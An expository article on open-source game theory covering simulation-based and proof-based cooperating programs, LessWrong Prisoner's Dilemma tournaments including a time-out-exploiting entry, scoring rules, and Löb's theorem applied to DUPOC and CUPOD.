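Suppose an opponent cooperates with the ε-grounded program with probability q. The program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, since it either stops at once or copies a simulated move. The opponent gains 3 whenever the program cooperates and gives up 1 whenever it cooperates itself, so on average it earns:

3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with q, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives it a payoff of exactly 2. If ε is above 2/3, the program cooperates so often without checking what the opponent does that the opponent does better by defecting.

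| ε | Average depth against a copy | Opponent that always cooperates earns | Opponent that always defects earns | Program earns against that defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 2 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

In his 2022 note, Oesterheld states the result for two programs that may use different values of ε. The programs form an equilibrium and both cooperate if neither value exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above 0. One program can therefore never stop at random, as long as the other sometimes does.

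If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, it is worthwhile as long as ε is below 1 − c/b. When b is only 10% larger than c, ε has to stay below about 0.09. A programmer who is unsure of the payoffs should therefore choose a small ε and accept the longer chains.

### Falling back on defection

Changing one word in the program makes it defect with probability ε and otherwise copy its opponent. When two copies of this program meet, the innermost simulation returns "defect", every layer repeats it, and both players get 0 instead of 2. This happens even if ε is one in a million, because a smaller ε makes the chain of simulations longer but the last one still returns "defect".

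Mutual defection isn't an equilibrium here. A player facing the altered program could submit one that always cooperates. The altered program would cooperate with it with probability 1 − ε, so the player would earn 3(1 − ε) − 1 = 2 − 3ε on average, or 1.97 when ε is 0.01. Submitting a copy of the altered program would earn the player nothing, because the copy's fallback keeps it from cooperating first.

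If one program falls back on cooperation and the other on defection, the result depends on which tends to stop sooner. If both stop with the same small probability ε at each turn, each cooperates about half the time and averages about 1 point. If the first stops with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.01, both cooperate more than 90% of the time.

### Unconditional cooperators and wasted computing

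The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Filan finds this "pretty sad". Oesterheld replies that submitting such a program may be less naive than it looks, because its author might have chosen it at random from a list. The first program on the list cooperates with everyone, and each later one cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. A program that defects against the first therefore loses the cooperation of the second. This works like the random depth counter, except that the author draws the number before submitting the program.

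Oesterheld's defence is convincing if the other player has thought hard about program games. It is weaker against careless opponents, and he agrees that exploiting them makes sense in a real tournament.

Exploiting them safely is difficult, however, because the program would need to know whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. It could test this by running the opponent against a program that always defects. But the opponent can read that program, recognise that it ignores its opponent's code, and behave well in the test and differently in the real game. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, makes this point about a similar test that uses a program that always cooperates.

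A small ε also wastes computing time, since two copies simulate each other 99 times on average just to pass "cooperate" back up the chain. Oesterheld suggests that a compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the depth directly, or skip the simulations altogether when every layer just copies the one below. This would work only for opponents whose code the compiler can analyse. Long chains can also exceed an opponent's time limit. The forum post describes a program that simulates its opponent for up to one second and defects if the simulation hasn't finished, so it can defect against an ε-grounded program that would have cooperated.

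### Three or more players

With three players, the natural extension is to simulate both opponents with probability 1 − ε. Each simulation then starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.01, the tenth layer contains more than 900 simulations on average. Cooper and colleagues show that the chance of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% for this ε. A smaller ε protects a two-player program against defectors, but it makes a three-player program less likely to produce any move.

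Simulating one opponent chosen at random avoids this growth. Cooper and colleagues test the idea on a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either gives everyone 1 point, including itself, or keeps 2 points. If a player defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), either because it simulated the defector or because it simulated someone who had. On average, the defector gains q points from its own defection and loses 2q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) points from the others' defections, so defecting brings no net gain if ε is at most 1/3.

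This works because a copied defection hurts everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues also give a game in which the players do need to know. Players 2 and 3 can each either give all three players 3 points or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish one of them by moving 3 points from that player to the other. If player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 3 defected first or was retaliating against player 2. If it punishes the wrong one, the original defector receives the 3 points.

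### Stopping every simulation together

Cooper and colleagues fix this by making all the simulations stop at the same point. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts the numbers before the first one below ε. That count, T, is the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If T is 0, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise, it simulates every player, including itself, with the first number removed from the list, then with the first two removed, and so on until the first T are removed.

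For example, let ε be 0.1 and let the list begin 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. T is 3. With three numbers removed, a simulated program sees 0.04 at the top of its list and makes its opening move. With two removed, it simulates that opening round and replies to it. With one removed, it has two earlier rounds to consider. The real program chooses its move based on all three simulated rounds, so it can see who defected first and use strategies such as the grim trigger. A simulated program cannot tell that it is in a simulation, because its list looks ordinary.

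No chain can go deeper than T, but the number of simulations still grows quickly because many branches repeat the same work. With three players and T = 20, the programs would run about a trillion simulations. Only 60 of them are different, one for each player in each earlier round, so a program can store each result and reuse it. Cooper and colleagues proved that, without storage, the expected running time is infinite if at least two of the programs have ε below 1/2. With storage, it is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided the programs' strategies are quick to compute.

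The main result is a folk theorem, which describes the payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium. Simulating programs can sustain roughly the same range of payoffs as the exact-copy program, and the players don't have to submit identical text. The players can also act on a shared lottery, but each must get strictly more than its punishment payoff, and ε must be small enough.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14, and the pirates who cooperated get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers enforce a split that leaves everyone with 9, whatever the third pirate does, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector. Suppose each program cooperates until it sees a defection and then hires a lawyer in every later round. A pirate that defects in one round gains 4 pieces if that round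 is the real game, and loses 1 if the real game comes later. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if the real game is at least four times as likely to come later as in that round. This ratio is (1 − ε)/ε, so ε must be at most 1/5.

The players need to share a source of random numbers and a way of reading it, which the original two-player program did not require. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld calls this a drawback of the new design. If the players choose different values of ε, the programs still halt, but they no longer match a repeated game, and the outcome is harder to work out.

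Programs may also have private random numbers, and a simulation that used them could differ from the real game. The design therefore hides any simulated move that depends on private numbers and lets the other programs punish the player for making such a move. Filan objects that a player might see nothing wrong with using its own random numbers, and Oesterheld accepts this as a reasonable point.

### What goes wrong without shared randomness

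Without a common list, each program can pass its own private list to its simulations. Those simulations still stop together, but the real opponents are using different lists, so one program may simulate a defection and punish it while another simulates the same players and finds everyone cooperating.

This is enough to break the pirates' agreement. Suppose pirate 1's program reads the number just after the one that stops the simulations, and defects if it is below 3/4. All the simulations that use a given list have the same number in that position, so running more of them doesn't make the defection easier to detect. Each of the other pirates detects it with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then averages 9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75 pieces, where 13 is its average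 when there are fewer than two lawyers. If they respond by defecting instead, it averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 pieces it would get by cooperating.

Cooper and colleagues proved that, without shared randomness, programs that work only by running each other can't sustain full cooperation between the pirates, as long as the programs don't deliberately run forever to punish someone. The depth of a program's simulations acts as its round number, and a program can detect only defections from earlier rounds. Let t be the latest round that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects from round t onwards. Pirate 1 gains 4 if pirate 2 misses the defection, and loses 1 if both other pirates hire lawyers. Even if pirate 3 always detects the defection, pirate 2 must reach round t + 1 with probability at least 3/4 to make defecting unprofitable.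 Pirate 2 could then defect from round t + 1 onwards, and pirate 1 would have to reach round t + 2 with probability at least 3/4 to deter that. This contradicts the definition of t as the latest round pirate 1 reaches that often.

The folk theorem does hold without shared randomness if each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each depending on one player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, because a player who cooperates gives the other 3 points and loses 1, whatever the other does. So is the game in which player 1 moves points between players 2 and 3. If player 2 defects there, it gains 5, but it loses 3 from player 3's retaliation and 3 from player 1's, each with probability at least 1 − ε. Player 2 therefore loses on average by defecting if ε is below 1/6. The two punishments don't have to happen together because their effects add up, unlike the pirates'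 lawyers, who are useless unless both appear at once.

Private randomness can also cause trouble between two players. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 then either keeps all $6 (greedy) or returns $4 and keeps $2 (fair). If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation is fair, player 2 can be greedy a quarter of the time and average $2.25. But if player 1 runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair, player 2 can't average more than $2, however often it is greedy. Player 2's program can simply be fair without simulating anyone, so the extra simulation doesn't create a loop. The private-list version of the ε-grounded program can't sustain this fair outcome, so the best design sometimes gives the two players different roles. Cooper and colleagues leave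 open exactly which outcomes simulating programs can sustain without shared randomness.

### When simulating and proving programs meet

Two players may avoid the regress in different ways. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld examined what happens when the ε-grounded FairBot plays against programs that search for proofs about their opponents.

| Proving program | What it must prove before it cooperates | Result against the ε-grounded FairBot |
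|---|---|---|
| DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") | The opponent will cooperate with it | Both cooperate |
| CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent") | If it cooperates, the opponent will too | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | The opponent will cooperate with it, and will defect against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ | Both cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε |

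CIMCIC is the easiest case to follow. The ε-grounded program either cooperates unconditionally or copies CIMCIC's move, so it cooperates if CIMCIC does. CIMCIC can prove this from the program's code, so both cooperate. DUPOC needs a stronger result from logic, Löb's theorem, but it also relies on the fact that facing the ε-grounded program is much like facing a copy of oneself.

PrudentBot's extra test is meant to catch unconditional cooperators. The ε-grounded program defects against an unconditional defector with probability 1 − ε, so it passes only if θ is at most 1 − ε. With θ = 0.99, the two programs cooperate if ε is 0.01. If ε is 0.02, PrudentBot defects, and the ε-grounded program loses 0.02 on average instead of earning 2. Oesterheld added θ because the original PrudentBot did not allow for chance. A player who wants to cooperate with such programs has a reason to keep ε far below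 2/3.

If 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, any two of these four programs cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. The exact-copy program defects against all four, and they defect against it, except that the ε-grounded program occasionally cooperates unconditionally.

These results mostly assume that the proving programs can search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. According to Oesterheld, Critch proved in 2019 that DUPOC still cooperates with itself under a suitable length limit. But Barasz and colleagues, who introduced PrudentBot, added a notice to their paper in 2021 that bounded versions of their results had yet to be proved. A modest length limit is probably enough for CIMCIC against the ε-grounded program, since the proof follows directly from two short steps of code. The effect of a length limit on PrudentBot is less clear.

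## Exploiting a time limit: evidence from program tournaments

How long a program takes to simulate its opponent depends on the opponent's code. If the program has a time limit, a slow opponent can make it run out of time before it answers. Two tournaments on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, give some evidence of how much players can gain by making their opponents time out.

### The 2013 tournament

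Alex Mennen organised the first tournament in 2013. Twenty-one players each submitted a program in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp, and every program played a single Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other 20. A program received its opponent's source code and had 10 seconds to cooperate or defect. If it ran out of time, crashed or returned anything else, that counted as failing to answer. In the payoff table, the row program's payoff comes first.

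| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent fails to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Fail to answer | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A program that fails to answer gets the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent gets the payoff for facing a defector. Mennen chose this rule so that no player would want their own program to fail or to make another program fail. A program always earns 1 point less by failing than by defecting, and it gains no more from an opponent's failure than from an opponent's defection.

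The limit was hard to enforce. Mennen's first automatic timer took about 18 seconds to stop an endless loop, so he decided to watch the clock and stop slow programs by hand.

### Why delay could still pay

Mennen's reasoning works for players who only want as many points as possible. But a forum member had offered half a bitcoin, then worth about $50, for first place, so players also had reason to care about rank. If two programs defect, each gets 1 point. If one times out instead, it gets 0 and the defector still gets 1, so the defector moves a point further ahead of that rival.

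Another forum member pointed this out before the tournament. Mennen agreed, but he expected the effect to be small in a large field. He also thought a program that examined its opponent closely enough to be tricked was probably looking for a way to cooperate.

The arithmetic supports him. Delaying a program that was going to defect takes 1 point from one rival, which lowers the average score of the 20 rivals by only 0.05. But if the delayed program was going to cooperate, the defector gets 1 point instead of 3 and so loses 2 points relative to everyone. The defector would have to delay 40 programs that were going to defect to make up for delaying one that was going to cooperate.

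### Sleepers and timers

A player named Quinn submitted a program that cooperated with unconditional cooperators. Against any other opponent, it waited 9 seconds and then defected. An opponent that ran it once could answer in time, but one that ran it twice needed 18 seconds, which was too long. In the discussion under *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), Quinn explained that anyone who tested the program that thoroughly would see it defect and would defect too. The program would get only 1 point from them anyway, so it "might as well lower their score by 1".

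Quinn had heard that opponents might delete the program's sleep command before running it, so the program also checked the clock to detect this. No opponent deleted the command. Another participant had considered making a program loop forever if its opponent's code was short, since short code probably meant that a larger program was simulating them both.

The usual defence was a timer. Several entries ran their simulations in a separate thread, and if one took too long, they abandoned it and defected. This avoids losing a point to a time-out but risks defecting against slow cooperators. One forum member, who didn't enter, had planned a different fallback for each test. The program would defect if its opponent was slow against a simple defector, but might cooperate if the opponent was slow against a program that mimics others, because that simulation can take a long time even if the opponent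 wasn't written to stall.

### What the scores show

Programs that ignored their opponent's code and acted at random took the top three places in the official results. A participant then reran the tournament 100 times, and the sleeping program came first.

| Program | Behaviour | Official score | Mean of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Slept, then defected, except against unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.08 |
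| selbram | Defected almost every time | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random, half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Defected at random, half the time | 38 | 32.03 |

Luck had a large effect on the official results. Three entries always cooperated, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. Over the 100 runs, their average scores were within 0.06 of each other.

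Quinn's program won the rerun, but sleeping can hardly have raised its average score. When an opponent timed out, the program got 1 point, the same as if the opponent had defected. It could have gained points only from an opponent whose timer fell back on cooperation, and the timers that participants described in the entries fell back on defection.

The program by selbram is the closest thing to a control. It was meant to copy the moves of opponents that simulated it properly, but in the official run it never slept and defected against everyone. Quinn's program finished 0.93 points ahead of it despite giving up about 3 points by cooperating with the three unconditional cooperators, so it must have earned about 4 points more than selbram's elsewhere.

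Those points probably came from programs that cooperated with any opponent that would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. The tournament rules included an example of such a program. Quinn's program passed that test without sleeping and then defected in the real game, earning 3 points each time.

Sleeping could still have affected the ranking by lowering rivals' scores, but it probably didn't lower selbram's. Selbram's program used the kind of threads that timers need, so it probably stopped its simulation in time. Quinn also noticed that one program that timed out against the sleeper had cooperated with selbram's, so sleeping may have lost Quinn's program 2 points. The rerun used the entries as submitted, so it didn't test Quinn's program with the sleep removed, which would be the most useful comparison.

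There were also only 21 programs, many of them simple. Four acted at random, and another crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code. We can't tell from the results how well sleeping would do against experienced players who expected it.

### The 2014 tournament

Another forum member ran an iterated version in 2014, in which 11 programs played each other for 100 rounds. They had 5 seconds per round, and the penalty for missing the limit was smaller. Programs could run their opponents but not read their code. After each stage, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the organiser repeated the whole contest 1,000 times.

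DavidMonRoBot, one of two joint winners, used time-outs to test whether its opponent relied on simulation. It ran the opponent, under a time limit, against a program that always times out. An opponent that did rely on simulation would get stuck, while one that didn't would answer at once. DavidMonRoBot played tit for tat against opponents that got stuck and looked for ways to exploit the others.

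It also kept its own simulations to a few hundred milliseconds so that opponents simulating it would be less likely to time out. In a long match, delay is risky because an opponent that can't finish its simulation may fall back on defection, which can set off many rounds of retaliation. The one entry that always defected never survived the first stage.

Two other entries used opposite fallbacks. TwoFacedTit cooperated if a test simulation took more than 10 milliseconds, and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot defected if its simulation didn't finish. In two of the 1,000 contests, one of these programs unexpectedly defected against the other mid-match, and mutual defection followed. Each time, the program that had defected first was knocked out. Participants suspected that an unusually slow simulation had caused the defection. If so, a brief slowdown was enough to reverse a program's choice and get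 the program eliminated.

The 2014 results also show that players can gain by hurting rivals even without exploiting the time limit. A program called TatForTit defected against CheeseBot, the other joint winner, three rounds before the end. Full cooperation would have given each program 300 points, but TatForTit finished with 298 and CheeseBot with 293. Giving up 2 points to lower its rival's score by 7 helped TatForTit win 32 contests. Rewarding players for their own points instead of their rank, as a participant suggested in 2013, would remove both this incentive and the incentive to stall.

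### Scoring rules that discourage stalling

If a tournament must have a winner, the simplest fix is probably to count a failure to answer as defection, as a forum member proposed in 2013. A program that times out against a defector then gets 1 instead of 0, so the defector gains no lead. But this rule biases results towards defection, because two slow programs that would have cooperated get 1 each instead of 2.

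Another participant suggested giving both programs −1 if either fails. Stalling would then lower the defector's score by 2 points, but an honest program would also lose points whenever its opponent crashed.

In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) replaces the deadline with a gradual penalty. A program that takes t steps has its payoff multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly below 1. In a blog post, *Discounted Time* (2008), he argues that a hard limit doesn't match how people value time, since it would mean we were happy with an answer after an hour and miserable with one after 61 minutes. Quinn's program exploited this kind of sudden drop, which came at 10 seconds.

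Suppose a computer runs a billion steps per second, sleeping counts as running, and δ is 1 − 10⁻¹², the value Fortnow suggests. Sleeping for 9 seconds then reduces the payoff by about 0.9%. An opponent that runs the sleeper twice before defecting loses about 1.8% of its payoff.

| Scoring rule | Delaying defector gets | Delayed opponent gets |
|---|---|---|
| No delay, both defect | 1 | 1 |
| 2013 rule, opponent times out | 1 | 0 |
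| Failure counts as defection | 1 | 1 |
| Failure gives both −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Discounting, opponent defects after 18 seconds | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| Discounting, opponent never halts | About 3 | 0 |

With discounting, a player who wants points has a reason not to sleep. A player who only wants to outrank the opponent still gains a lead of 0.009 by sleeping, but that is less than a hundredth of the lead under the 2013 rule.

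The last row is more troubling. In Fortnow's model, a program that never halts gets 0, and its opponent gets the best payoff possible for the action it chose, because Fortnow doesn't want to punish a player for the other program's slowness. For a defector, that payoff is 3. A program could therefore defect at once in the real game but loop forever when run against an unconditional cooperator. Running a program this way is a common test, and an opponent that used it without a timer would never halt, so the defector would earn about 3 instead of 1.

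Fortnow's equilibrium programs avoid this problem by simulating only the game they are actually playing. Each program first checks whether its opponent is the agreed program. If it isn't, the program simulates the opponent's play in that game and responds with the action that hurts the opponent most. Any delay in the simulation is also a delay in the opponent's own run, so it lowers the opponent's payoff too, and an opponent that loops forever gets 0.

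Fortnow proved a folk theorem for these programs, which shows that players can get payoffs arbitrarily close to any they could reach with a shared lottery. The punishing player doesn't randomise, and δ must be close enough to 1. Each player puts a random string in its program, and the two strings together determine the result of the lottery, so neither player can rig it alone and they don't need an outside source of shared random numbers.

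The theorem requires payoffs of zero or more. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used in earlier sections, mutual defection pays 0, so discounting that payoff does not penalize stalling. A program that cooperates with a defector gets −1, and discounting would bring that loss closer to 0, rewarding the program for being slow. Adding 1 to every payoff fixes both problems.

Penalizing players for the time they take can also discourage them from checking their opponent's code. If a player's payoff before the penalty is the same whether or not it reads the code, it does better to answer at once. Fortnow's theorem therefore excludes some games in which a player has nothing to gain from cooperating.

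### Programs written by language models

Reading an opponent's code without running it also avoids the delay, if the reader can predict what the code will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could predict if each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for 10 rounds with a program that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time even when the code had no comments or meaningful class names. Models were less accurate on programs that used random numbers, which had also misled simulators in 2013.

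In the main experiment, a model called Kimi-K2 wrote both players' programs in Python. The programs played 10 rounds, and the model rewrote each one after seeing its opponent's code and the results. Each of the 10 runs had 10 such turns. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first turn and later relied more on past moves. The instructions allowed modules for random numbers, mathematics and text matching, but not one for making a program sleep, so the experiment provides little evidence about Quinn's tactic.

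In a smaller experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. If the comparison was inconclusive, the programs were to fall back on a strategy such as tit for tat, or defect if unsure. Over 10 runs of 20 rounds, they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. The instructions also suggested cooperating at first, and tit for tat keeps cooperation going once it starts. The high rate may therefore come more from the fallback than from any recognition of similar code.

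In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players write their strategies in plain language instead of as programs. A language model reads both strategies and rules whether the first player shares a sum of money or keeps it all. If the model's answer is malformed, the system asks again, up to three times. None of the 281 rulings used up these attempts, so no answers were missing.

The judge still had to settle cases that the strategies left open. One strategy, Mirror, shares only with players who would share with it, so a match between two Mirrors has two fixed points, as with the copying programs. The judge ruled that Mirror shares, and this ruling took the place of the programmer's fallback.

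## Acting when no proof is found

A program can also predict its opponent by searching for a proof about the opponent's code. The search never runs that code, so the opponent can't stall it by sleeping, but the search still has to end at some point. Critch and colleagues study what happens when it ends without a proof by comparing two programs, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Each has a proof budget k, the maximum length in characters of any proof it considers.

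```
DUPOC(k), given the opponent's code:
    look through every text of up to k characters
    if one is a proof that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k):
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect

CUPOD(k), given the opponent's code:
    look through every text of up to k characters
    if one is a proof that the opponent defects against CUPOD(k):
        defect
    otherwise:
        cooperate
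```

Both programs use a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers, so the system can express what any program does. Critch and colleagues assume the system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements.

DUPOC cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates, and CUPOD defects only after proving that its opponent defects. Because the proof system is sound, DUPOC never gets −1 and CUPOD never defects against a cooperator, whatever the budget.

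### When the budget is too small

CUPOD(10), described earlier, cooperates with an unconditional defector because no proof of the defection fits within its ten-character budget. CUPOD(10⁹) has a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages. The proof is far shorter than that, so the program finds it and defects.

DUPOC makes the opposite mistake with an opponent that always cooperates. If DUPOC's budget is too small to prove that the opponent will cooperate, it defects and gets 3, while the opponent gets −1. With a large enough budget, it cooperates and both get 2. Too small a budget therefore hurts DUPOC's opponent, whereas it hurts CUPOD itself.

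In both cases the opponent makes the same move whatever the search finds, so a longer search only makes the prediction more accurate. But when two copies of the same program meet, the move each program predicts depends on what the search finds.

### Two copies

DUPOC cooperates with its copy only if it finds a proof that the copy cooperates, and the copy is looking for the same kind of proof. Such a proof seems to require showing that the copy proves that the first program proves that the copy proves, and so on, which no finite text could do. If so, both searches fail and both programs defect. The same reasoning suggests that two CUPODs cooperate.

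Critch and colleagues posed the DUPOC question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After discussing it in small groups for five minutes, about 95% expected the search to end without a proof, but for large k it finds one.

| Match | What the regress argument predicts | What happens for large k | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC against DUPOC | Both defect | Both cooperate | 2 each |
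| CUPOD against CUPOD | Both cooperate | Both defect | 0 each |

Two DUPOCs cooperate even though they fall back on defection, whereas two ε-grounded simulation programs with the same fallback both defect.

Two DUPOCs cooperate, because Löb's theorem can be used to show that a proof of their cooperation exists within the limit of k characters. At first, mutual defection seems equally possible. If a short enough proof exists, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes its conclusion true. If none exists, both defect, which is consistent with there being no proof. The copying programs also had two fixed points, and the programmer's fallback decided between them. The fallback has no such influence here, because whether a short enough proof exists is a fact about the formal system.

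### Löb's theorem

Let p be a statement, and let □p mean "the system can prove p". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if the system can prove □p → p, it can also prove p.

The condition □p → p means that if the system can prove p, then p is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this condition only when it can prove p itself. If p is a contradiction, the condition means that the system is consistent. A system that could prove its own consistency could therefore prove a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

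The logician Raymond Smullyan told a story about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. A patient who reasons like the formal system, and knows that believing in the cure would make it work, comes to believe in it and recovers.

For two DUPOCs, let p be "both copies cooperate", and ignore the budget for now. Their code shows that □p → p, because if a proof of p exists, both copies find what they are looking for and cooperate. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

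1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if the system can prove Ψ, both copies cooperate", or Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → p). Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose that the system can prove Ψ. It can check that proof, so it can also prove □Ψ. Ψ and □Ψ together give p, so the system can prove p. Therefore □Ψ → □p.
3. The programs' code gives □p → p. Combining this with step 2 gives □Ψ → p.
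4. By step 1, □Ψ → p is equivalent to Ψ, so the system has now proved Ψ.
5. Since the system can prove Ψ, □Ψ is true, and step 3 gives p. Both copies cooperate.

For two CUPODs, let p be "both copies defect". Their code again gives □p → p, so the same five steps prove that they defect.

The regress argument fails because a proof about a search doesn't have to simulate that search. A simulation would have to reproduce every step, including any simulations inside it, but the proof needs only the fact that the search will find a suitable proof if one exists. The proof can therefore use a single self-referential sentence in place of an endless chain of simulations.

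DUPOC(k)'s decision never depends on what a version of itself with a smaller budget would do, so we also can't analyze it by working down from k to smaller budgets, as one might reason backwards from the last round of a repeated game.

### Fitting the proof into the budget

Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof, so it does not show that two programs with a finite budget will find one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version that does. Let p(k) be a statement about budget k, such as "two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate". Suppose the system can prove that, for every large k, p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters. Then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold, and the system can prove this too.

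The argument repeats the five steps while keeping track of length. Ψ(k) now refers only to proofs of up to √k characters. Step 2 needs a proof of Ψ(k), a check of that proof and a few connecting lines. Critch estimates that in a practical system the check is longer than the proof by at most a constant factor. The total is a multiple of √k plus a small amount, which is less than k once k is large enough, so both programs would find the proof of p(k).

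Step 5 requires a proof of Ψ(k) that fits within √k characters. Steps 1 to 4 can be written once for all large k, and applying them to a particular k only requires inserting that number. The proof's length therefore grows with the number of digits in k, which grows much more slowly than √k. In binary, a billion takes 30 digits and a trillion takes 40, while their square roots are about 32,000 and 1,000,000. The proof therefore fits within the limit once k is large enough.

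The published proof had a gap. Levine reports that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found it while checking a list of open problems, and that Critch corrected one of the theorem's conditions in July 2026. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) then proved the theorem for a specific formal system. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

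Their version uses a limit they proved on the length of a check, a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length, instead of assuming that a check is at most a constant number of times as long as the proof. Their limit is much looser, so √k would be too long for Ψ(k), but the argument still works if Ψ(k) refers to proofs whose length grows like a power of log k.

### What the fallback does and what the statement does

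DUPOC is protected from exploitation because it defects whenever its proof search fails. The search can fail because the opponent defects, because the opponent's code is too complex or because the budget is too small. CUPOD cooperates when its search fails, so an opponent can exploit it by defecting in a way that is hard to prove.

When two copies of a program play each other, the result depends on which statement they try to prove. DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and CUPOD defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so each statement is self-fulfilling between copies. With a large enough budget, the searches succeed and neither program uses its fallback, so two copies of DUPOC cooperate and two copies of CUPOD defect. Critch and colleagues report that many readers expected CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily because it seems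 nicer.

Changing how a program responds to a proof separates the two effects. Duclaux and colleagues describe AntiBot, a program that searches for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed within the search budget, both copies would find it and cooperate, so the proof system would have proved a false statement. Because the system is sound, this can't happen, and both copies defect at every budget. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout AntiBot gives a program that always cooperates with its copy.

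| Program | Searches for a proof that its copy | Response to a proof | Fallback | Two copies at large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | Cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | Defects | Defect | Cooperate | Both defect |
| AntiBot | Defects | Cooperate | Defect | Both defect |
| AntiBot with the actions exchanged | Cooperates | Defect | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

DUPOC and AntiBot have the same fallback but get opposite results when each plays a copy of itself. The fallback determines the result between copies only if an agent's response to finding a proof would make the proved statement false.

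### Legible cooperation

DUPOC rewards only cooperation that it can verify within its budget, which Critch and colleagues call legible cooperation. If an opponent is written to cooperate but its code is too tangled for DUPOC to analyse, DUPOC defects and the opponent gets −1. A player who expects to meet DUPOC therefore has a reason to submit code that is easy to analyse.

Critch defines a broad class of "G-fair" programs, which cooperate if they can prove that their opponent cooperates. Their budget is k plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. The allowance matters because a proof about the opponent has to include the opponent's budget, which is part of its code. Critch proved that any two G-fair programs cooperate if both values of k are large enough, even if one is far larger than the other and the programs are written in different languages. Cooperation is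 therefore much less fragile than with the exact-copy program.

Cooperation is also possible when agents act partly at random. Critch and colleagues consider a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. Two copies with a large budget both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 0.95.

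### DUPOC against CUPOD

In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The programs are mirror images, which suggests that they make opposite moves, and DUPOC must then be the one that defects because no opponent can exploit it. This argument assumes that the formal system treats the two actions alike, which it may not. If it represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, a proof about one could be shorter than the matching proof about the other.

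Duclaux and colleagues solved this by using a proof system that treats the actions identically. It has a name for each action and an axiom that one name stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the names throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

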